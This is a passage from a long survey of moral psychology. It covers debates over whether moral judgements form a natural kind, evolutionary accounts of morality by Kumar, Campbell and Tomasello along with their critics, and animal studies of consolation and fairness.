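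Scans also cannot settle whether moral judgements are a natural kind for a more general reason. Chemical analysis can show that jade is two minerals, but a list of active brain regions does not show what a judgement consists of in the same way. One region does many jobs, so two judgements may share a region without sharing much else. Different regions can also do the same job, much as cogs and transistors can both add. Scans can provide strong evidence against the claim that a dedicated mechanism produces every moral judgement, but other methods are needed to find out whether moral judgements involve similar thoughts.

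### Turiel's test and its critics

In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel devised one such method. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, the leading researchers on moral development, had held that young children do not distinguish morality from convention. Turiel suspected that they do, and he needed a test that would work on children too young to know the word "moral".

As Stich describes it, the child first hears a short story, perhaps about one child pushing another off a swing, and says whether that was OK. The experimenter then asks whether it would be OK in a faraway country, when the child's grandparents were young, or if the teacher said there was no rule against it. A judgement counts as moral if the child thinks the act is wrong both here and in other times and places, whatever the authorities say. It counts as conventional if the child thinks the act is wrong here but would be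 fine elsewhere or with the teacher's permission.

By their fourth birthday, and often earlier, children typically treated pushing as a moral violation and wearing pyjamas to school as a conventional one. Piaget and Kohlberg were wrong about how early children make this distinction. Stich, who criticises how people have used the test, calls the finding a major achievement.

Some philosophers and psychologists went further and concluded that if generality, independence from authority and a concern with harm regularly come together in people's judgements, psychologists may have discovered what a moral judgement really is. Stich (2011), in *We're All Connected*, explains this reasoning with an example from biology. People once called whales fish, and biologists corrected this usage when they discovered that whales and fish belong to different natural kinds.

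Daniel Kelly, Stich and three colleagues challenged this conclusion in 2007. They objected that most of the evidence came from schoolyard cases, and they asked adults about a wider range of harms, including the whipping of a sailor and the physical abuse of military trainees. Many participants thought whipping a sailor was wrong today but had been acceptable on a ship three hundred years ago. Many also thought abusing trainees was wrong if the military authorities had forbidden it but acceptable if they had approved it. These participants answered questions about serious physical harms in the same way that Turiel's children had answered questions about pyjamas.

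Defenders of Turiel can reply that the two versions of each story differ in more than date or permission. Participants may have assumed that an eighteenth-century sailor accepted the risk of whipping when he signed on, or that officers who approve rough training have a good reason for it. They might then be applying a general principle, such as "don't hurt people without consent or good reason". This is plausible for at least some participants. But it means that experimenters can't infer a person's principle from their answers alone, and the test was attractive largely because it seemed to allow that inference.

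Acts that do no obvious harm also raised a problem. The anthropologist Richard Shweder compared people in Chicago with orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India. The Indian participants thought it a serious moral wrong for an eldest son to get a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, while the Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel and colleagues replied that the Indians believed the son's behaviour would keep his father's soul from salvation. Given that belief, the act is harmful, so the two groups may have disagreed about souls rather than about what makes an act wrong. Haidt designed his stories about the dog and the chicken to avoid this reply, and he asked participants directly whether anyone was hurt.

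Stich argues that the three researchers were testing for different things. Shweder asked, among other things, whether the act was a sin and whether someone should stop or punish it. Haidt asked whether seeing it would bother the participant. Turiel's group regards punishment as irrelevant to whether a judgement is moral, and neither Shweder nor Haidt asked Turiel's question about authority. Each could therefore have been right about the judgements that his own test identified. Stich adds that two later studies, from 2016 and 2020, did use Turiel's test on harmless taboo violations in non-Western societies and found that some people treat them as moral violations, as Haidt had said.

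The problem extends well beyond this dispute. Some researchers ask people how "immoral" an act is, but Chinese and Hindi may have no good equivalent for "morality". Others ask people whether they agree with statements that seem to the researchers to express moral judgements. Jennifer Cole Wright and colleagues told participants to call an issue moral if they thought its rightness or wrongness was "non-negotiable and objectively grounded". Ten percent then classified rape as a non-moral issue, and 72 percent said the same of the death penalty. Presumably few of those 10 percent thought rape was acceptable, so they had probably understood the instructions in a way the researchers did not intend.

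Until psychologists agree on which judgements count as moral, they cannot straightforwardly test whether moral judgements share a nature. For example, a theory that moral judgements are general and independent of authority will do well if researchers use those features to choose the sample. Edouard Machery goes further and suggests that the category of the moral is a historical invention.

### Kumar's cluster of features

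The philosopher Victor Kumar thinks that moral judgements are a natural kind despite the counterexamples. On his view, people who judge an act morally wrong tend to think of its wrongness as serious, general, independent of authority, and objective, meaning not just a matter of opinion. None of these features is essential.

Many biological kinds work this way. Tigers typically have stripes, four legs and a taste for meat. A white tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger, and it doesn't refute zoologists' generalisations about tigers. These features go together because tigers share an ancestry and a way of developing, which is why a zoologist can study some tigers and draw conclusions about others. If moral judgement is a kind like this, the stolen pencil is still a moral wrong, though not a serious one, and whipping on an old ship is still a harm, though some people don't judge it in general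 terms. Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley's counterexamples then lose much of their force, because they show only that no feature is present in every moral judgement.

Kumar's view also fits the brain evidence reasonably well. He locates the unity in how people conceive of wrongness, so it does not matter if they reach that conception by imagining a punch in one case and feeling disgusted in another. Parkinson and colleagues themselves say that moral judgements may share "family resemblances", meaning that they resemble one another without any one feature being common to all. Kumar's view requires more than resemblance, because a cluster of features is only a list unless something explains why they occur together.

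It is less clear that the features cluster. Turiel found that some of them occur together in young children's judgements about swings and pyjamas, but Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that they more often occur separately in adults' judgements about armies and ships. Few studies have measured all four features together across a wide range of acts, and Turiel's own group leaves seriousness out of the test because it thinks seriousness has no bearing on whether a judgement is moral. Most of Wright's participants declined to call the death penalty a moral issue, and they may not have thought of it as objective, or may have been puzzled by the word "moral".

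These are gaps in the evidence more than objections to the idea. Kumar's view would be in difficulty if people in several societies answered the same questions about many different acts, and the four features went together no more often than chance would predict. It would also be in some difficulty if the features went together just as often in judgements about etiquette or religious ritual. Kumar has shown that moral judgements could be a natural kind without having a common essence, but not yet that they are one. His later work with Richmond Campbell gives an evolutionary account of where such judgements come from.

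### Whether every wrong is a perceived harm

A bolder defence of unity returns to the content of moral judgements. According to the theory of dyadic morality, which the psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein developed, people judge an act immoral when they perceive a "dyad" of an agent intentionally damaging a vulnerable patient. Murder fits this pattern perfectly, and on this theory other wrongs fit it more or less closely.

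In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) define harm as something people perceive intuitively and by degrees, not as something an outside observer could establish. They propose that the more harm people see in an act, the more immoral they find it, and that people tend to see a victim when an act already strikes them as immoral. This feedback could help explain how two groups that start with a mild disagreement about, say, pornography end up far apart, with one seeing more and more victims and the other seeing none.

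The theory allows a different reading of Haidt's best-known evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes a story about a brother and sister who have sex and take extraordinary precautions against pregnancy. Participants who condemned them said that a child might have birth defects. When the experimenter reminded them of the precautions, they kept their verdict and said things like "I don't know why it's wrong, it just is." Haidt concludes that they had condemned the pair immediately and were making up reasons afterwards. Gray and Schein can say that the participants did see a possible victim and were slow to believe a story in which there wasn't one. Such doubt is reasonable, since incest often does hurt somebody in ordinary life.

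Researchers can test these readings by giving people little time to respond. If victims are an afterthought, people under time pressure should mention fewer of them. Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward reported in 2014 that such participants instead saw more victims in supposedly harmless wrongs. This suggests that people perceive harm quickly and sincerely, but the feeling that something is wrong could still come first.

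The two theories disagree most sharply about purity. Moral foundations theory treats purity as a separate foundation with its own psychological mechanism. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* rejects such mechanisms, and *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* supports this view with a review of how psychologists defined and measured purity in papers from 1990 to 2019. The review found that researchers had used the word for a mix of concerns with little in common except that they did not involve obvious harm to another person. That is a serious problem for a theory that treats purity as one thing. It also affects the imaging results, since a program that recognises "purity violations" may be recognising whatever a particular set of researchers put under that heading. Parkinson and colleagues' disgusting scenarios, for instance, were all about sex.

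*Moral Pluralism*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, cites research on disease as evidence for separate foundations. People in regions with a history of more infectious disease gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity, but not to harm or fairness, even after researchers controlled for politics, gender, education and age. If concern about purity were just a form of concern about harm, we would expect the two to rise together. A defender of the dyadic theory could reply that people who live with infection have good reason to see harm in unfamiliar food and unfamiliar sexual practices, so they perceive different harms without caring more about harm. Either way, loyalty, authority and purity moved together, so the finding suggests two groups of concerns at most and doesn't support five or six foundations.

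The brain evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017) found that violations of harm and purity produced converging patterns in a network resembling the one people use to think about other minds. The dyadic theory would predict roughly this, since seeing an agent and a victim means thinking about minds, but so does thinking about anyone's behaviour. Hopp and colleagues found distinct patterns for each foundation, as moral foundations theory would predict, but one would also expect these patterns if people were perceiving several types of harm.

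Gray and Schein seem to be right that people who condemn an act usually see some harm in it, and that researchers have been too quick to call acts harmless. Their stronger claim, that perceived harm is what makes a judgement moral, is harder to defend. Their own theory allows that people sometimes see a victim *because* the act already strikes them as immoral, and in those cases something other than the victim must have made it seem immoral. Schein and Gray hold that condemnation also depends on negative feeling and the violation of a norm, which could explain this. Including these factors makes the theory much more plausible but also much less monist. Seeing harm, feeling bad and knowing the local rules are different abilities, and a person might be good at one and poor at another. Schein and Gray themselves accept a form of moral pluralism, in which people hold various values and can see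 harm in very different things.

Ross's case of two dying men, one of whom has made the other a promise, is a useful test of the dyadic theory. Most people think the man should keep his promise even though doing so cannot affect anyone's trust in promises. The theory can explain this if people think breaking the promise would hurt the other man, even though he is dying. Some people probably do think this, but others may think he should keep his word simply because he gave it, and it would be hard to find a perceived harm behind every such judgement.

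### Unity of function

Greene (2018), in *Can We Understand Moral Thinking without Understanding Thinking?*, accepts that nothing in the brain appears to be devoted to morality. When people make moral judgements, they weigh options, apply rules and keep track of who believes what, using the same processes they use when morality isn't involved. But Greene thinks moral thinking can still be a proper subject for science. Mechanically, a motorcycle is more like a lawnmower than a sailing boat, and a sailing boat is more like a kite, but both are vehicles because of what they do. Moral thinking may likewise be unified by its function, which in Greene's view is to let otherwise selfish individuals enjoy the benefits of living together.

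This type of unity holds up best against the evidence, partly because it requires neither a special brain region nor a single emotion, and because it allows for judgements that perform their function badly. Traffic laws are less of a problem for it than for Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley's sixfold test, because Greene only has to say what moral judgements have in common, not what distinguishes them from everything else. For the same reason, his account cannot establish where morality ends.

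It also supports fewer generalisations than a natural kind would. Someone who knows that both machines are vehicles can predict that people will use them to travel, but will not know how to repair one from having taken the other apart. Similarly, a psychologist who knows only that condemning theft and condemning incest serve the same broad purpose might reasonably expect people to teach both rules to their children and shun those who break them. But she should not expect a drug that dulls disgust to have the same effect on both judgements, or a child to grasp both at the same age.

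Dividing moral judgements by how people reach them may be more useful than dividing them by topic. *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, a dissertation in moral psychology, distinguishes intuitive from deliberative judgements, which draw on different mental resources and motivate people in different ways. On this division, a snap judgement about a theft may have more in common with a snap judgement about incest than with a magistrate's considered judgement about the same theft.

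## Morality built from emotions, norms and reasoning

In *A Better Ape* (2022), Kumar and the philosopher Richmond Campbell argue that human morality has three main elements (emotions, norms and reasoning), which arose at different times. *Precis of A Better Ape* (Kumar and Campbell, 2023) divides this history into four stages. Biological evolution shaped apes and early humans between about 10 and 2 million years ago. From then until about 300,000 years ago, genes and culture evolved together, each affecting which changes in the other lasted. Between about 100,000 and a few thousand years ago, most of the important changes were cultural. In the last few hundred years, people have also gained some control over how their societies develop, partly by reasoning about them.

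### Emotions for living and hunting together

Chimpanzees, bonobos and humans all have some capacity for sympathy and loyalty, so Kumar and Campbell conclude that their common ancestors did too. These "binding" emotions let apes defend their group, raise young together and keep up friendships with allies.

Early humans came to depend on more demanding kinds of cooperation, which required the "collaborative" emotions of trust and respect. Warner's review of *A Better Ape* repeats the book's example of two hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but can catch a stag only together. Each has to let the rabbits go and trust the other to stay at his post. Sympathy doesn't help much, because a hunter can feel sorry for his partner and still expect him to run after the first rabbit. The hunters also need some respect for each other as partners, or the stronger one will take all the meat and the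 weaker one won't come again.

If one hunter does run after a rabbit, the other will probably resent it, and the one who ran may feel guilty. Bollard (2023) explains in *A more thought-ful ape* that these "reactive" emotions depend on the other four. People feel them when somebody, perhaps themselves, has failed to show sympathy, loyalty, trust or respect.

The book suggests that trust and respect may have emerged as early as the first members of the human genus, about two million years ago. Kumar and Campbell claim that humans have these emotions to a much greater degree than other apes and can adapt them better to circumstances. Humans could therefore restrain older tendencies to attack outsiders and dominate the weak when restraint helped them live together. But this restraint was partial, and Bollard notes that the book attributes hostility between groups, and the subordination of women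 within them, partly to limits on whom people felt sympathy or respect for.

### Norms, and the institutions that added more of them

Respect may move a hunter to give his partner some of the meat, but a norm such as "equal shares for everyone who hunted" specifies how much. *Humans, the Norm-Breakers* (Andrews, 2023) quotes the book's definition of norms as "culturally transmitted social rules" about how to behave towards others in one's group. People expect one another to follow these rules, and they punish offenders by gossiping about them, withholding help or shunning them. According to the book, norms let people coordinate precisely even when their way of life was changing quickly.

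Humans evolved the ability to learn and internalise norms during the second stage, between about 2 million and 300,000 years ago. Someone who has internalised a norm follows it without needing a fresh threat or reward each time. The book leaves open how the first norms arose. Hunters who usually shared equally may have started to think they should. Or, as the philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests, norms may have begun in toolmaking, as standards for the right way to make an axe.

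Emotions affected which norms lasted. People who already feel sympathy are more likely to remember and teach a rule to help injured companions than a rule to beat them. Kumar and Campbell call this fit between norms and emotions "resonance" and think it produced five clusters of norms. Sympathy supported norms about harm, loyalty supported norms about kinship, trust supported norms of reciprocity, and respect supported norms of equality (elsewhere they say autonomy). Norms of fairness draw on both trust and respect. The rules within a cluster can differ a good deal. One society may divide meat equally and another according to effort, and both are following norms of fairness.

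The book holds that only the emotions and the ability to learn norms are innate, and that these are enough to explain why distant societies have similar rules. This differs from moral foundations theory, at least as the book describes it, in which Haidt and his colleagues hold that the content of the core norms is innate.

Norms of purity and authority came later. About 100,000 years ago, people began to live in tribes, each made up of several groups that shared a language and identity. Religion helped to hold a tribe together, because people who believed they shared mythical ancestors could treat one another as brothers and sisters. Families, religions, governments, economies and armies then shaped norms of their own. Kumar and Campbell (2023), in *Response to Louise Antony*, a reply to a hostile review, add that hierarchical institutions spread after the rise of agriculture and created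 norms requiring people to submit to authority. If purity norms also grew out of many different institutions, it is less surprising that psychologists have used "purity" to cover such a mixture of concerns.

### Reasoning, and the abolition of slavery

Norms sometimes conflict or fail to cover a new case. Warner imagines two people arguing over the meat from a hunt. One thinks everyone should get an equal share, and the other thinks those who contributed most should get more. Since both care about fairness, they can argue from a shared value, and either might persuade the other. Kumar and Campbell think humans could reason this way by the end of the second stage, and that such reasoning helped them apply old norms to new situations and reach agreement.

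Bollard reports some of the book's evidence that people reason better together. On the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards one must turn over to test a rule, groups are four times as likely as individuals to find the answer. But people tend not to listen to someone they despise or suspect of lying. The book therefore argues that reasoning together depended on respect and norms of fairness, which would make reasoning a distinct but not independent part of morality.

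In "consistency reasoning", people notice that they judge two similar cases differently and have to decide what to do about it. In *Moral Progress for Better Apes*, May illustrates the options with the change in American attitudes to gay people. Many people who condemned gay people in general discovered that a friend or relative they loved was gay. They could condemn that person too, accept gay people in general, or find a morally relevant difference between that person and other gay people. Love made it hard to reject the person, and also hard to believe in such a difference.

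Kumar and Campbell explain Britain's abolition of slavery in 1834 in much the same way. Abolition followed about fifty years of argument in churches, pubs, newspapers and parliament, during which abolitionists went from a small minority to a large majority. White Britons already had a norm against treating white people as property. Many of them thought it did not protect Africans, whom they believed to be less intelligent and to lack moral character. Eyewitness reports and former slaves' speeches at public meetings undermined that belief.

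Without a relevant difference, these Britons could restore consistency by extending the norm to Africans or by giving it up for everyone. Logic favours neither option. Presumably few people considered the second, because they cared too much about their own freedom and their neighbours'. Sympathy and respect for the speakers would also have pushed them towards the first. On this account, people began with a norm they already held, consistency reasoning required them to extend it or give it up, and emotion helped lead them to extend it. The public meetings also contributed by bringing white Britons into contact with people whose testimony they would not otherwise have heard.

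Louise Antony, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts, criticised the book's account of moral progress in a 2023 review in NDPR, an online journal of philosophy reviews. Drawing mostly on examples from the United States, she points out that slaveholders had close and often intimate contact with the people they enslaved, yet slavery lasted for generations. It ended through a war and a series of political manoeuvres, and Lincoln had not campaigned on abolition. She also argues that many enslaved people won support through principle rather than emotion, as when Elizabeth Freeman won her freedom in court in 1781 by arguing that slavery contradicted the new Massachusetts constitution.

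Freeman's case is less of a problem for the book than Antony suggests, since holding a state to its own declared principles is a good example of consistency reasoning. The slaveholders are more of a problem, but Kumar and Campbell reply that living near one another is not enough, and that oppressed people also need to hold roles with status and power. They add that they are describing only one cause of moral progress, not necessarily the most powerful. This is reasonable, but it means the British case illustrates how emotion, norms and reasoning could work together without showing how much of abolition they explain.

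Contact may not even be the right cause. May points out that black and white people interact more in Alabama than in California, though racism is no less common there. He thinks mutual trust and respect matter more. One of his examples is Megan Phelps-Roper, who left a fiercely anti-gay church after strangers on Twitter argued with her kindly. Bollard would add another psychological factor, the tendency to think that everyone of a given race or sex has the same deep and fixed nature. White Britons who thought of Africans this way could have dismissed one eloquent speaker as an exception, so they may have needed to change how they thought about groups as well as how they felt about individuals.

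### How good the evidence for separate parts is

Antony's more basic complaint about the evolutionary history is that skeletons and stone tools show almost nothing about what anyone felt. For example, the book cites the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy for its claim that grandmothers, aunts and fathers increasingly helped with childcare. Antony checked the cited work and found that Hrdy was inferring prehistoric family life from recent foraging societies and other primates. Antony calls much of the book a "just-so" story, a plausible account of how a trait might have been useful, without evidence that it spread for that reason.

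Kumar and Campbell reply that they were combining the best-supported theories from many fields, including primatology, archaeology and developmental psychology, and that Antony's doubts apply to all research on ancient minds. This is largely true, but it is a weak defence. If several theories rely on the same living apes and foraging societies, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each theory had separate support. Rival explanations are also easy to think of. For example, resentment might have spread because it deterred cheats on the hunt or because it deterred bullies at home, and we can't tell which from skeletons.

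Antony also questions whether morality has separate parts at all. The book treats loyalty, trust, language and reasoning as traits that evolved one by one, but Antony suggests they might belong to a "pleiotropic package". Pleiotropy occurs when one gene affects several traits, so a single change might have produced many of these abilities together. This is a good objection to the book's timetable but a weaker one to pluralism about capacities, because abilities with a common origin can still be distinct, just as colour and hearing are distinct traits even though one gene can make a cat both white and deaf.

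The most important objection for pluralism is that the argument is circular. According to Antony, Kumar and Campbell use evolution to show that morality has many parts, but their evolutionary story already assumes those parts. They reply that they took the parts from psychologists and philosophers such as Haidt, Paul Bloom and Shaun Nichols, and used evolution only to explain why a mind with those parts makes sense. This avoids the circularity, but it also means that their history adds little independent support for pluralism, which has to rest on the psychology, some of which is disputed.

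One of the alternatives Antony prefers is an innate "moral grammar". Susan Dwyer and John Mikhail compare morality with language, which many linguists think children could not learn from what they hear unless they were born with some of its structure. Mikhail uses this idea to explain why most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. He appeals to a rule against battery and a principle that causing harm as a side effect can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. Antony cites evidence that small children show the same pattern.

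In reply, Kumar and Campbell cite work by Nichols and others on how much people can learn from limited evidence by tracking statistical patterns. They think this work fatally undermines the argument for an innate moral grammar, whereas Antony regards the question as open. They concede that the book is selective and does not rule out every rival. If Mikhail were right, they would have to give up the claim that no norms are innate, but a few innate rules could still exist alongside sympathy, guilt and learned norms. Only a grammar that produced all moral judgement would threaten the idea that morality has several parts.

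### What joins an emotion to a norm

The five clusters depend on resonance, but Bollard complains that the book never defines resonance precisely. She suggests an account based on the common view that emotions represent things as being a certain way. Fear, for example, represents a dog as dangerous, and resentment might likewise represent a share of meat as unfair. A norm would then resonate with an emotion when both concern the same thing. This would also explain why people react differently to the same event. If two hunters each get a small share, one may see it as an insult and the other as a fair return for an easy day, and only the first will resent it.

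This solution creates a difficulty, because if an innate emotion already represents acts as fair or unfair, then some moral content is innate, and the book is closer to Haidt than Kumar and Campbell think. Bollard points out that Haidt and his colleagues describe people as prepared to *learn* norms, which also brings Haidt's view closer to theirs. Kumar and Campbell could say that the innate content is very thin, perhaps just a sense of being treated as an inferior, and that culture fills in the rest. That would probably be enough for their purposes, but they would need to say so explicitly.

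May doubts that trust and respect are emotions and would call them attitudes. A woman can trust her sister for forty years without feeling anything on most days. She would show her trust in what she expects of her sister and what she is willing to let her handle. If May is right, part of what the book calls the emotional core of morality may consist less of feelings than of settled ways of treating people.

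In *An even better ape*, Odenbaugh (2023) also raises objections about the intrinsic motivation of moral norms, that is, about whether people follow them for their own sake. This is hard to determine even for living people, because a hunter who has internalised the rule of equal shares will divide the meat the same way as one who only fears gossip, as long as others are watching.

Andrews thinks the book ties norms too closely to guilt, resentment and punishment. In a society that forbids defecating in the street, adults will teach a small child who does it rather than punish the child. If a man openly kills and eats a neighbour, the others may be too frightened to resent him. She proposes that a norm exists wherever members of a community maintain a pattern of behaviour by any means, including praise and teaching. Under this definition, other animals may have norms. Her examples show that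 norms can work without guilt or punishment. But her definition includes people who conform only to please others, so it does less to explain why anyone would follow a norm in private, which the book's idea of internalising norms was meant to explain.

### Tomasello's shorter list of ingredients

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studies social understanding in apes and children, derives many of the same results from fewer components. *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello, Melis and colleagues, 2012) proposed that distinctively human cooperation came from working together for mutual benefit, whereas most theories had concentrated on altruism. *Precís of a natural history of human morality* (Tomasello, 2018) extends this to morality, starting from interdependence. If I can't eat without a partner, I have a reason to care whether my partner is alive and well.

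The first step came about 400,000 years ago, when early humans, probably *Homo heidelbergensis*, began getting most of their food by working together. Anyone who hogged the food or could not coordinate with others found no partners and went hungry. The survivors developed what Tomasello calls joint intentionality, in which two people pursue a goal as "we" while each keeps track of his own role. Suppose one hunter chases an antelope and the other spears it. Both know what each role requires, whoever fills it. They could swap roles, and neither can succeed alone, so they come to see each other as equally deserving of the meat. Tomasello thinks the human sense of fairness began this way. The hunters can also commit themselves in advance and agree, at least implicitly, that whoever backs out deserves blame. A hunter who then backs out blames himself too, which is how Tomasello explains guilt.

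The second step came about 150,000 years ago, as groups grew and competed with one another. People now depended on strangers from their own culture, whom they recognised by how they talked or prepared food, and the "we" expanded to include the whole culture. Some of its norms were only about conformity, but those that drew on the older senses of sympathy and fairness became moral norms, which people regarded as objectively right. Anyone who broke a moral norm had to justify doing so in terms the group accepted, for example by saying that he had neglected his duties because he was saving a child in trouble.

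Tomasello's first step happens much later than Kumar and Campbell's earliest date for trust and respect, and it is hard to tell from the fossils which is right. The theories' difference in structure is more important. Kumar and Campbell treat trust, respect, guilt and the learning of norms as additions to an ape's mind, each with its own function. Tomasello derives most of them from the ability to form a "we" and put it ahead of "me". Sympathy is the main exception, since he thinks apes already had some. His theory therefore comes closer to tracing morality to one capacity, although he calls human morality "a bit of a motley".

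In the British Society for the Philosophy of Science's review of Tomasello's *A Natural History of Human Morality*, the reviewer asks why evolution would have produced moral judgement when better strategic reasoning might have served the same purpose. A hunter clever enough to see that cheats lose their partners would share the meat without considering what his partner deserved. One possible answer is that people prefer partners who won't cheat even when they could get away with it. But this works only if people can tell such partners from those who are only pretending, and Tomasello's summary does not explain how they could.

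### Whether one function makes morality one thing

Kumar, Campbell and Tomasello all think that morality developed largely because it helped people cooperate. Morton had argued in 1996 against a conclusion one might draw from this view, that there is a single best moral code, namely whichever one makes cooperation work best.

He agrees that people need moral codes to get along. Each person benefits from cooperating, but also from pretending to cooperate, from detecting when others are pretending, and so on without end. Social animals less intelligent than humans could manage with fixed routines, and more intelligent ones could work everything out from first principles. Humans can do neither, so they need shared norms that are simple enough to follow. In the ideal case, everyone could understand the norms, everyone would suffer if many people broke them, and perfect obedience to them would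 satisfy people's desires better than obedience to any other norms. Morality would then be like a mountain with one peak, and a society would improve by obeying its norms more strictly.

Morton thinks several sets of norms would leave people generally well off, with different winners and losers under each, and that it is often hard to say which is better overall. People's desires also change with their society, so they can't rank all the possibilities in advance. Some improvements require things to get worse first. If a few people in a feudal society began to behave like modern capitalists, they would ruin themselves, and if a few more joined them, they would ruin everyone. Most people would be better off if nearly everyone did it, but someone who judged each step by its immediate results would never get that far.

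Some codes can still be better than others. For Morton, one way of life is objectively better than another if a person brought up in both would choose it. A utilitarian such as Hare could also accept most of Morton's argument, and say that different societies need different everyday rules but total welfare justifies them all. The argument therefore counts against a single best code more than against a single basic principle. It does show that knowing morality is for cooperation isn't enough to work out what a society's rules should be.

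Capacities can also be separate even if they all serve one function. Teeth, stomach acid and the gut all serve digestion, but a person can lose their teeth and keep the rest. On Kumar and Campbell's account, sympathy existed for millions of years before anyone followed a norm, and an animal could have it without being able to reason about fairness. Their theory is therefore pluralist about capacities, even though some depend on others. Tomasello's theory is less pluralist, because someone who could not form a "we" would lose fairness, obligation and guilt together and keep only sympathy.

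The function of sustaining cooperation also doesn't have to be anyone's moral principle. A person who stops to help a bleeding stranger is thinking about the stranger, not about cooperation. As a principle, "do whatever helps people cooperate" would sometimes be terrible advice. Slave traders needed crews, bankers and buyers who could rely on one another, and many of them cooperated very well. Kumar and Campbell count abolition as progress because people extended a norm to those it had wrongly excluded, regardless of how well the traders worked together.

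## Which moral capacities other animals have

Comparing animal species is another way to test whether morality has separate parts. If one species comforts companions in distress but enforces no rules, and another enforces rules but comforts nobody, then neither capacity depends on the other. A single species with only one of the capacities supports half of that conclusion. For example, an animal that felt concern but could not reason about right and wrong would show that concern can exist without moral reasoning, but not that moral reasoning can exist without concern.

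An experiment can fail to detect a capacity because the task makes no sense to the animal. It can also appear to show a capacity the animal lacks. A rat that frees a companion, for example, may care about it or may only want company. Researchers therefore have to weigh a moral reading of each positive result against a simpler explanation.

### Concern for others

In 1964 three researchers at Northwestern University gave rhesus monkeys a device that delivered food but also gave another monkey a painful shock. Simoneau-Gilbert (2025), in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, recounts that most of the monkeys stopped using it, and that one went without food for five days and another for twelve. The monkeys may have cared about the victim, or they may only have found the sight of another animal in pain unpleasant, which would have led them to do the same thing.

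In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) tested whether rats would act to end a companion's distress. Once a day for 12 days, they put a rat in an arena where its cagemate was shut in a small container with a door that the free rat could tip open. Of 30 free rats, 23 learned to open the door quickly and reliably. Only 5 of 40 did so when the container was empty or held a toy rat, or when their cagemate was already free behind a screen. In another test, nine rats also had a second container holding five chocolate chips. They opened both containers equally fast and, on average, left their cagemate one and a half chips.

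Another possible explanation is that the rats wanted company. To test this, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues changed the arena so that the trapped rat could escape only into a separate compartment. Nine rats continued to open the door for a cagemate over several weeks but stopped opening it when the container was empty. However, these rats had already learned to open the door in the original arena, where doing so brought them company. Silberberg, Allouch and Sandfort (2014), in *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain “rescue” behavior in rats*, began with the separate compartment, and their free rats did not learn to open the door. Rats that had learned the action earlier kept doing it even when it no longer freed anyone. The trapped rats also often went back into the tube, so it may not have distressed them for long.

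In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) first trained rats to open the door of a container. The rats then opened it sooner and more often when it held a cagemate than when it was empty. A cagemate's presence clearly matters to rats, but the experiment doesn't show why. Even Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues conclude only that the rats act to end distress, which may be the cagemate's or their own.

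The evidence is better from prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs and raise their young together. Burkett, Andari and colleagues (2016), in *Oxytocin-dependent consolation behavior in rodents*, separated two voles that lived together and gave one of them five mild foot shocks, each paired with a tone, over 24 minutes. When the pair reunited, the other vole licked and groomed its partner for longer than it did after a separation without shocks. It had not seen the shocks, so it was not reacting to a threat it had witnessed. The grooming also calmed the shocked voles. Those that rested alone were more anxious in a later test than unshocked voles, but those that spent the same few minutes with their partner were not.

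The shocked voles did not groom their partners more, which is evidence against the idea that voles groom one another whenever they are anxious. A better rival explanation is that the observer grooms its partner to calm itself. The observer's level of a stress hormone rose in step with its partner's when a clear barrier kept them apart, but did not rise when they could touch. *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, a commentary on research with mice, likewise reports that caregiving lowered the stress hormone in both animals.

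A vole that relieves its own distress by comforting its partner may still be concerned for the partner. A father who picks up his crying baby also feels better when the crying stops, and we don't conclude that he doesn't care about the baby. A better test would be to give the vole an easy way to leave. It should leave if it only wants to escape its own distress, and stay if it is concerned for its partner.

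The voles comforted mates, siblings and familiar cagemates but not strangers. Blocking the hormone oxytocin in a brain region called the anterior cingulate cortex stopped the extra grooming. Meadow voles, a closely related species that does not form pairs, showed no such response. Most macaques, the group that includes rhesus monkeys, do not console one another either, although they are much more closely related to humans than voles are. Consolation therefore seems to depend more on a species' way of life than on its intelligence.

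Researchers first described consolation in great apes. After a fight, a bystander may approach the victim and make friendly contact. Observers have since reported similar behaviour in elephants and in members of the dog and crow families. All of these reports come from watching natural conflicts, so other motives are hard to rule out. A bystander might, for example, be calming a victim that could otherwise attack it.

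Experiments on helping in apes have had mixed results. In *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, researchers at a Ugandan sanctuary let chimpanzees release a peg attached to another chimpanzee's box of food. Releasing the peg let the other animal get the food for some chimpanzees and locked the box for others, but they released it regardless. Some earlier reports of helping may therefore describe apes that liked to operate the apparatus.

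### Fairness

The best-known evidence for a sense of fairness in animals comes from an experiment the primatologists Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal published in 2003. Two capuchin monkeys sat side by side and took turns trading tokens with an experimenter for food. When both received cucumber, they usually cooperated. When one received a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the other, still offered cucumber, often refused to trade or threw the cucumber away. Brosnan and de Waal concluded that capuchins are averse to inequity, meaning they object to getting less than a partner.

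A simpler explanation is that a monkey that can see a grape no longer wants cucumber. Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* that the capuchins also refused more often when the experimenter put the grape in an empty cage, where no other monkey could get it.

In *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) compared the two explanations using the original data from 23 experiments, which covered 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. In every experiment, an animal could accept or refuse a reward while a partner got better food or did less work for the same food. The partner's better treatment had no statistically significant effect on refusals. Merely showing the animal a better food did have a significant effect, raising the odds of refusal by a factor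 of about 1.7. To isolate the social comparison, Ritov and colleagues then looked only at trials in which better food was on display, and found that it made no difference whether a partner received it.

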